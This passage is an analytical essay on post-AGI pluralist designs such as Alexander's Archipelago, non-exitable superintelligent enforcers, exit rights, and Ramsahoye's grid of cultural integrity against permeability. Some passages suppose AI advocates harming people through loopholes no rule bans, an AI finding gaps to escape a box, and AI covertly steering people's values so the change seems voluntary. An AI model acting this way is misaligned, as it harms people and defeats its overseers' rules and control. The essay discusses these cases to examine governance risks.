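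Thomas Cederborg, who writes about which goals people should give to a powerful AI, objected that the rules wouldn't protect people even if the system enforced them perfectly. His argument runs as follows:

1. Each advocate faithfully pursues what its person wants.
2. Some people's wishes involve harm to others, so some advocates will want to hurt particular people, who had no say in the matter.
3. Only the baseline rules protect those people.
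4. The advocates are much cleverer than the humans who wrote the rules, so they can find kinds of harm that no human thought to ban.
5. An advocate can therefore hurt someone without breaking any rule.

In his example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone, but he insists that an ethical AI build his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. Bob's advocate can't torture Steve, so it designs OldSteve, the person Steve would have become under certain circumstances. OldSteve gladly agrees to exist because he believes he has a moral duty to do so. He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, without anyone torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself, and the advocate can make many copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a very long time.

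Roko answered that this would be a problem only if the advocates were far more capable than the AIs that policed them. Roko added that people who live far apart rarely hurt each other, and that few criminals pursue a vendetta across continents. Cederborg replied that he had already assumed perfect enforcement, and that stronger police don't help if the advocate hasn't broken a rule. He compared this to locking a clever AI in a box. Closing every gap that humans can find doesn't help if the AI can find others, so he argued that it would be better not to build an AI that wants to get out.

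Roko also suggested that AIs could help negotiate better rules. Cederborg warned that the result would depend on what happened if the talks failed. One earlier scheme would have made a random person dictator in that case. This gave people who enjoy hurting others a strong bargaining position, presumably because everyone else would concede a great deal to avoid being ruled by them, and nobody noticed the flaw for a long time.

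Roko's next defense was a "cosmic block" that would keep Bob's advocate from knowing that Steve existed, and would delete Steve from Bob's memory if necessary. Cederborg answered that the advocate would still want to punish any heretics it could find. It might discover Steve while negotiating with other advocates, or infer his existence from his effects on friends and coworkers. Thoroughly erasing Steve from memory would also mean erasing every conversation about him, so the advocates would have to work out what people want from badly damaged memories.

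Roko conceded that even with Steve hidden, the advocate might invent someone similar and mistreat her in a way that no test for torture would detect. Roko suggested using Alexander's class for children to teach OldSteve about the other worlds and offer him a way out. But OldSteve already knows everything he needs to know and suffers anyway, and the class does not help someone designed to want to stay.

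The rules are also hard to write. The AI Futures Project's space supplement suggests that working out exactly what counts as torture or slavery may take an advanced superintelligence. An enforcer that could act on the spirit of the rules might stop Bob's advocate, but it would be deciding for everyone what counts as harm. That would revive the dispute over indirect harm that Alexander designed Archipelago to avoid, except that a superintelligence would now settle it.

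Cederborg would rather keep advocates from ever having the goal of hurting people. Under his alternative, each person would have a say in which goals concerning them any powerful AI adopts, so Steve could help decide whether Bob's advocate would aim to punish Steve. Roko thought that sharing influence over one AI's goals would cause much more conflict than giving people separate places to live.

### The price of a veto

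Some people will object to what others do in their own worlds, however well the block works. Roko proposed letting anyone cancel a computation by giving up resources equal to those it used, with the system destroying both sides' resources. An objector could then stop one hated activity without attacking ELYSIUM as a whole, and both sides would have good reason to negotiate first to avoid the loss.

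Cederborg pointed out that using the veto is a small sacrifice for people who have more than they need. Suppose 100 people hold one unit each, and 55 of them turn against the other 45. The 55 can burn 45 of their own units to destroy the others' 45. That leaves the majority with 10 units, or about 0.18 each, which may be plenty if they want only long and modest lives.

Each member of a larger majority would lose less. Ninety people could wipe out the other ten and keep 80 units, or about 0.89 each. Unequal wealth would make the veto even more dangerous, because one person with 90 units could destroy the holdings of 99 people who shared the remaining 10 and have 80 left.

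Even a small group could use it for blackmail. Ten people with modest needs could order others, one at a time, to change how they lived. They would lose one unit only when someone refused, so they could carry out the threat nine times and still have a unit to live on.

Roko wanted to ban threats that people don't carry out, and argued that a majority this hostile would stop anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg replied that such a group would mean its threats, and would burn the resources if it couldn't make them. He also doubted that the majority would resist before ELYSIUM was built, when its members would still be ordinary people who hadn't coordinated and didn't know what their advocates would want.

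Guaranteeing everyone a minimum share that no one could veto would limit the damage. If everyone kept at least half a unit, the majority of 55 could destroy only 22.5 of the minority's 45 units. But this wouldn't help OldSteve, because people can't veto a computation they don't know about, and the cosmic block would hide from Steve what happened in Bob's world.

### An enforcer that nobody can leave

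Protecting people's right to leave any community requires an authority that can overrule every community, and nobody can have a right to leave that authority. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls this a "non-exitable enforcement layer". Under Forethought's plan, settlers may leave for another star, but they must take the enforcer, called the nightwatchman, with them.

The survey's author thinks the problem probably isn't fatal, because classical liberals already accept a state that people can't opt out of. But people can flee an ordinary state for another one, and a state depends on its people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, workers can strike, and taxpayers can rebel. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that even democracies could become autocratic once their economies and armies no longer need human labor. A superintelligent enforcer wouldn't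 need human labor even at the start.

One commenter on the night-watchman post suggested several enforcers with separate territories and free movement between them, so that people could leave an enforcer they disliked. Some territories would allow riskier AIs than others, which the commenter was willing to accept to avoid a worldwide tyranny. This trade is reasonable if the worst a lax territory can do is ruin itself. If one territory could trigger vacuum decay and destroy the others, the same enforcer would have to cover all of them, so nobody could leave it.

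The framework also has to last, so its rule against imposing permanent rules must itself be permanent, or at least very hard to change. The survey suggests treating this rule like a constitution, which people can amend if enough of them agree, but notes that a rule hard enough to change is in effect locked in.

None of these texts explains in detail how such an enforcer could come to power legitimately. The survey finds the same gap in most hopeful visions of the future, which describe a stable world but skip the dangerous years in which people compete to shape it. *AI 2040* at least tries to lengthen those years by having the American and Chinese governments hold back a superintelligence that would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

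Another commenter on the night-watchman post, who also wrote *A path to human autonomy*, saw two likely ways to create the enforcer. A single country with a decisive lead could launch it alone, or a coalition could build it together. The first would amount to conquest, even if the conqueror then kept the peace. In a coalition, every founding member would be tempted to break away and seize the lead, so all of them would have to be watched constantly. The commenter doubted that such a coalition could last, but thought it might lead to a more durable arrangement.

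The night-watchman post contains an argument against using a treaty, even though a treaty would look more legitimate. The post explains why nobody should claim space too early by imagining that in 1700 England gave up its claims in Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. It says such a treaty would have no authority today, because the great powers of 1700 couldn't speak for future people and didn't understand what they were giving away. Both objections apply to a treaty in which two governments hand control of the world's armed force to a superintelligence. Later generations could retire the superintelligence only if every major power agreed, and any power that benefited from the arrangement would have good reason to refuse.

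## Whether people could really leave, and whether communities would stay different

Even if an enforcer stops communities from preventing people from leaving, some people may be unable to go. To leave, people have to know that other communities exist and be able to want a different life. They also need a way to travel, a community that will admit them, and something to live on when they arrive. AGI might make some of these easy to provide and others harder.

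### What it takes to leave

Young men in the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect, had a legal right to leave. Some chose to, and the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, reports that many of the "lost boys" who left by choice ended up isolated, unemployed or abusing drugs, which may have discouraged others from leaving. She thinks a state should add "entrance paths" to the right to leave by helping people who leave find work, leisure and a place in civic life, much as it helps documented immigrants.

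After AGI, a boy who left his community without a trade might be no worse off than his new neighbors, since machines would do nearly all the work. He would still need an income that moved with him, because communities don't always let departing members take a share of the property. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give two expelled Hutterites part of their colony's assets. An AI could teach him the local language and customs, but he would still have to make friends.

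Travel on Earth should become cheap enough to give everyone the free ticket Alexander imagined. A digital mind could move as quickly as a file, but it can't walk to an embassy, so whoever runs its computer could block its request to leave.

Finding a community that will take newcomers may be harder. With abundance, newcomers would no longer strain a community's budget, but some people will still want to live only among people like themselves. Communities also won't need newcomers' labor. Alexander's factory owner had to bargain with workers who might leave, but an owner with robots could replace them all. People might therefore keep the right to leave after AGI but lose much of the bargaining power it once gave them.

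AI could tell everyone about other communities, or help rulers keep anyone from hearing of them. A reviewer of *Liberal Pluralism*, by the American political theorist William Galston, considers people who accept only one form of birth control and want to keep others from learning about the rest. The reviewer challenges Galston with one of his own questions: why should one person serve merely as a means to another's well-being? The same question applies to Archipelago's rule against memetic contamination, because some members enjoy a community free of outside ideas only because others never hear of those ideas.

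Leaving a community will always involve some loss. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy, who holds that a culture people could leave without losing anything wouldn't count as a culture. Liberals disagree about how much a state should do beyond ensuring that people can leave. In *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration*, Daniel Weinstock describes one camp that thinks the state has nothing to correct as long as people can leave a way of life that limits their rights. The other camp wants the state to step in anyway, for example when a community restricts women's education. Alexander mostly sides with the first camp on adults and with the second on children.

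### Too easy to leave, or too hard

The LessWrong post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* raises the concern that leaving would be too easy. It argues that if anyone can start a new island, people will leave over any quarrel or threatened punishment. It also argues that strict people imagine their rules applying to others, and that monarchists imagine themselves on or near the throne. It therefore predicts that most communities will shrink to one or two people.

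The critic also thinks some people would find it too hard to leave. A self-sustaining community with modern comforts has to be large, and its members may put up with oppression because they depend on the goods it makes. UniGov could supply those goods, but this would give it much more power.

Both arguments can be right because they apply to different people. People leave if they can provide for themselves; otherwise they stay and endure. If AGI let a single household make everything it needed, nobody would have to tolerate a tyrant to get medicine or shoes. But neighbors would have less reason to make up after a quarrel. Archipelago might drift toward Roko's separate utopia for each person without anyone planning it.

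The critic also has moral objections. They argue that letting a community make all your decisions isn't freedom, even if you chose the community. They say that separating people who disagree makes their opinions meaningless without settling their disagreements, and that trust and generosity are less admirable when people show them only to others like themselves.

Reading the essay against Alexander's intentions, the critic also argues that the islands would really be home to people the economy doesn't need, such as the unskilled, the homeless and drug addicts, and that everyone else would be glad to have them living happily out of the way. After AGI, the economy could need almost nobody, and the owners of the machines might send the rest of humanity to the islands.

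The best replies in the comments address a different complaint, that a story with a magician in it can teach nothing about the real world. One commenter answered that no model transfers completely, and gave the example of atomic theory, which helps people understand chemical reactions but is a poor guide to how electricity flows through wires. The critic replied that requiring training for every dog would make sense if all dogs were seven feet tall, but that this doesn't justify requiring it for dogs of normal size. Another commenter saw the model as a standard for judging real decisions, and gave the secession of California or Texas as an example of a step toward Archipelago.

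These are reasonable defenses of using an imaginary world, but they don't address the argument that communities would break up. Such a breakup would be a flaw even in a world with a wizard and plenty of islands.

### Two hundred people in Montenegro

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought about 200 people to Montenegro for a two-month experiment he called Zuzalu. They came from circles interested in Ethereum, longevity, AI and rationalism, the movement around LessWrong. *Why I Built Zuzalu* (Buterin, 2023) presents the experiment as a test of whether online networks could become real communities.

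Buterin returned to the subject in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (December 2025). By then, later "pop-up" communities on the same pattern had become shorter-lived, smaller and more generic, and their organizers had largely given up on new forms of government and on winning legal autonomy. He now wants permanent sites, though he fears they will turn into glorified coworking spaces. He still thinks communities are worth building, because a person alone can't create clean air, shared work habits or limits on technology, but he doesn't expect most people to live in them.

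He also predicts that cultural and legal experiments will happen separately. "Tribes" would develop new habits and values, while "zones", run by governments or businesses, would try out new rules. Alexander's islands combine the two, since each charter sets out both a way of life and a government.

Zuzalu is weak evidence about life in Archipelago because its residents chose to come and had other homes to return to. It also lasted only two months, which is too short to learn whether children raised there would stay. But the later pop-ups suggest that communities can lose what makes them distinctive even when nobody attacks or absorbs them.

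Alexander has had similar doubts. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama had argued that liberalism gives people room to build close communities of their own. In *Slightly contra Fukuyama on liberal communities* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, August 2025), Alexander said he liked the theory but wondered whether it worked. The average person, he said, has a church they don't attend and a political philosophy that mostly amounts to jibes on Twitter. He suggested that greater wealth might help. One reader objected that money wouldn't solve the problem of willpower. As in Alexander's donut problem, the reader expected to be better off without a phone but still hadn't thrown it away.

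The economist Robin Hanson thinks Buterin underestimates how hard it is to restore cultural variety. In *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, he separates shallow parts of culture, such as food and clothes, from deep ones, such as attitudes to family, war and death. He says small groups can easily vary the shallow parts, but testing deep ones would require many new cults, each isolated enough to keep its children as members and stay distinctive for generations. He thinks Buterin's experiments are far too open for that. He argues that centuries of easier talk, travel and trade have already removed most of the world's deep variety, and he expects groups like the Amish to inherit what is left after modern civilization declines.

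If Hanson is right, the communities most likely to stay different are the ones that make leaving hardest. AI could easily provide the isolation he calls for, but much of the harm would fall on the children in those communities.

### Children, made minds and travelers

Alexander relied on a compulsory class for children, but Ben-Porath would direct policy at adults. She worries that a state which reshapes a community's schools and inheritance rules to make leaving realistic may destroy the way of life that other members value. The state can also act crudely, as when Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a ranch belonging to Jeffs's sect after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage. Some of the women didn't want to go.

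*The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes a middle position. Schools wouldn't have to teach children to choose all their beliefs rationally, but they would have to make sure that children could leave if membership became too painful. Alexander's class has roughly this aim. Waiting until adulthood wouldn't help a child who was suffering now.

AI could make the class much less effective. A child who spends an hour a week with the UniGov teacher, 40 weeks a year for 12 years, gets 480 hours of class. If an AI tutor built by her community talks with her for four hours every day, it will have about 17,500 hours over the same period to argue against what the teacher says. UniGov would have to inspect the tutor as well as send a teacher.

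*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* raises the possibility that a community could create digital minds designed never to want to leave, however badly their lives are going. They could know about every other community and have the means to move, and still never ask to go. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to control what kinds of minds anyone may create, and somebody would have to decide which designs were acceptable.

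In Galston's terms, people have "expressive liberty" when others don't stop them from living by their deepest beliefs. *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston* (Bolagnos, Dumitru and colleagues, 2006) explains that expressive liberty concerns the fit between beliefs and actions, whereas autonomy also concerns where the beliefs came from. This lets Galston respect traditional believers who never questioned their upbringing. But a mind built to love its community would have expressive liberty too, which is why this case is difficult.

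Where beliefs came from doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody chooses their genes or parents. A better test might be whether a mind's wish to stay depends on how its life is going. Someone could make a mind that loves mathematics without wronging it, provided it would want to leave a place that treated it cruelly. An inspector could test this by making a copy's life worse and seeing whether it asked to leave, but that would be cruel. Working out the answer from the mind's design would be better, if anyone learns how.

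Someone who moves to a community 100 light-years away would have to choose it based on news that is already a century old. The journey would take another century even at nearly the speed of light, so they would arrive in a society about 200 years older than the one they chose. If they turned back at once, they would get home at least 200 years after they left.

The destination could promise to preserve its old way of life for people already on the way, but that would let travelers dictate how later generations lived. A more modest safeguard would be for every star system to have a neutral settlement, like UniGov's capital, that had to admit anyone. Travelers would at least have somewhere to stay while they learned how the local communities had changed.

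### Ramsahoye's grid

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) asks how a world of many communities might go wrong after AGI, and mentions UniGov. Ramsahoye compares possible worlds by their "cultural integrity", which is how well communities pass on their way of life to children and newcomers, and their "membrane permeability", which is how easily people and ideas move between communities.

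| | Borders mostly closed | Borders mostly open |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures preserve themselves well** | Sealed communities that nobody can leave | A stable plural world |
| **Cultures preserve themselves poorly** | Cultural collapse | Takeover by one culture |

In the stable plural world, people move freely and learn from other cultures without their own cultures dissolving. Ramsahoye thinks this is possible only if defenses against hostile persuasion are reliably stronger than the persuasion.

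One culture could take over in three ways. An idea might spread like a virus without anyone intending it to. A country with a decisive lead in AI might impose its culture on the rest. Or everyone might adopt the same attractive vision of a good society. Ramsahoye would regret even a good vision being adopted everywhere, because people would lose whatever other ways of life had to offer.

Fear of takeover could lead communities to seal themselves off. AI would screen every message at the border, and rulers might create members who never wanted to leave. Even if everyone began in the community they liked best, anyone who later changed their mind couldn't move.

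Collapse happens when communities fail to pass on their cultures and closed borders keep out anything that might revive them. Ramsahoye compares this to medieval Europe, which recovered through contact with the Islamic and Byzantine worlds, except that these communities would have no outside world to help them. Some collapses might be temporary or recur in cycles, while others could last for millions of years.

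Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the article, calls the central difficulty the "Symmetry Problem". Defenses that protect a community from takeover can also trap its members and silence dissent. Opening the borders helps those members but may let in a culture that takes over the community. Communities might seal themselves even if no central government ordered it, because the ones that stayed open would disappear.

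Alexander's rules seem to avoid this dilemma by treating different kinds of openness separately. Ramsahoye's permeability covers ideas coming in, people coming in and people going out. UniGov lets a community refuse ideas and immigrants but never lets it stop anyone from leaving. The compulsory class brings the dilemma back because it forces communities to let in outside ideas.

It is hard to say how much children should be told about other communities. A list of communities and embassy addresses wouldn't help a child imagine living anywhere else. A vivid film about life on another island might, but her parents moved away to avoid that kind of thing.

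Aggarwal thinks the answer depends on whether defenses can be selective, and regards this as an open question. One selective rule would forbid outsiders from sending unwanted messages but let any member ask UniGov questions in private. The class would then only have to teach children that they could ask. This rule would protect communities from a flood of advertising for other ways of life, but UniGov's answers would give it a great deal of influence.

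### When everyone chooses the same life

Communities could become alike even if nobody used force or deception. Suppose a community of 1,000 people has just enough children to replace each generation, and a tenth of every generation freely leaves. If nobody joins, about 350 people will remain after ten generations and about 120 after twenty. The community could hold steady by having about 11 percent more children or attracting newcomers, but then communities that were good at either would gradually replace the others.

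The survey's liberal pluralists would accept this loss of variety if every choice was free. That is consistent, and the alternative is to make people stay in a dying community to preserve it. But each departure changes the choices of those who remain. The last families may leave because the school has closed and their children have nobody to play with, though they would have preferred the old life. AI could keep the school open for three pupils, but they would still have few other children to play with.

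Free choice is also hard to distinguish from manipulation. Ramsahoye imagines AI steering a population's values so gradually that people experience every change as voluntary, so asking them whether they chose freely wouldn't reveal the manipulation. The survey's author notes that it is hard to tell an AI that represents someone's preferences from one that quietly shapes them, and that this is harder to police when everyone has their own AI.

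One test for manipulation is whether the persuasion would still work if its target knew how it was done. If someone joins a religion after reading its best arguments, learning why a friend lent her the book probably won't change her mind. If an AI tried thousands of messages on simulations of her until it found one that exploited her grief, she might reconsider if she found out. The test isn't perfect, because people who understand advertising still respond to it, and people also choose sound arguments to suit their audience.

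Isolated communities could provide another kind of evidence. If they came to live the same way without ever having been in contact, they couldn't have manipulated each other, although similar AI advisers might still have pushed them all in one direction. Getting this evidence would require keeping some communities sealed for a long time, which would prevent any members who wanted to leave from doing so.

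It would also help if UniGov stored records of abandoned ways of life and reserved land or computing power for anyone who wanted to revive them. If later generations knew about an old way of life, had the means to restart it and still didn't want to, that would be some evidence that their ancestors gave it up freely. The evidence would be weaker if the culture that replaced the old way of life had built the AIs that taught them about it.
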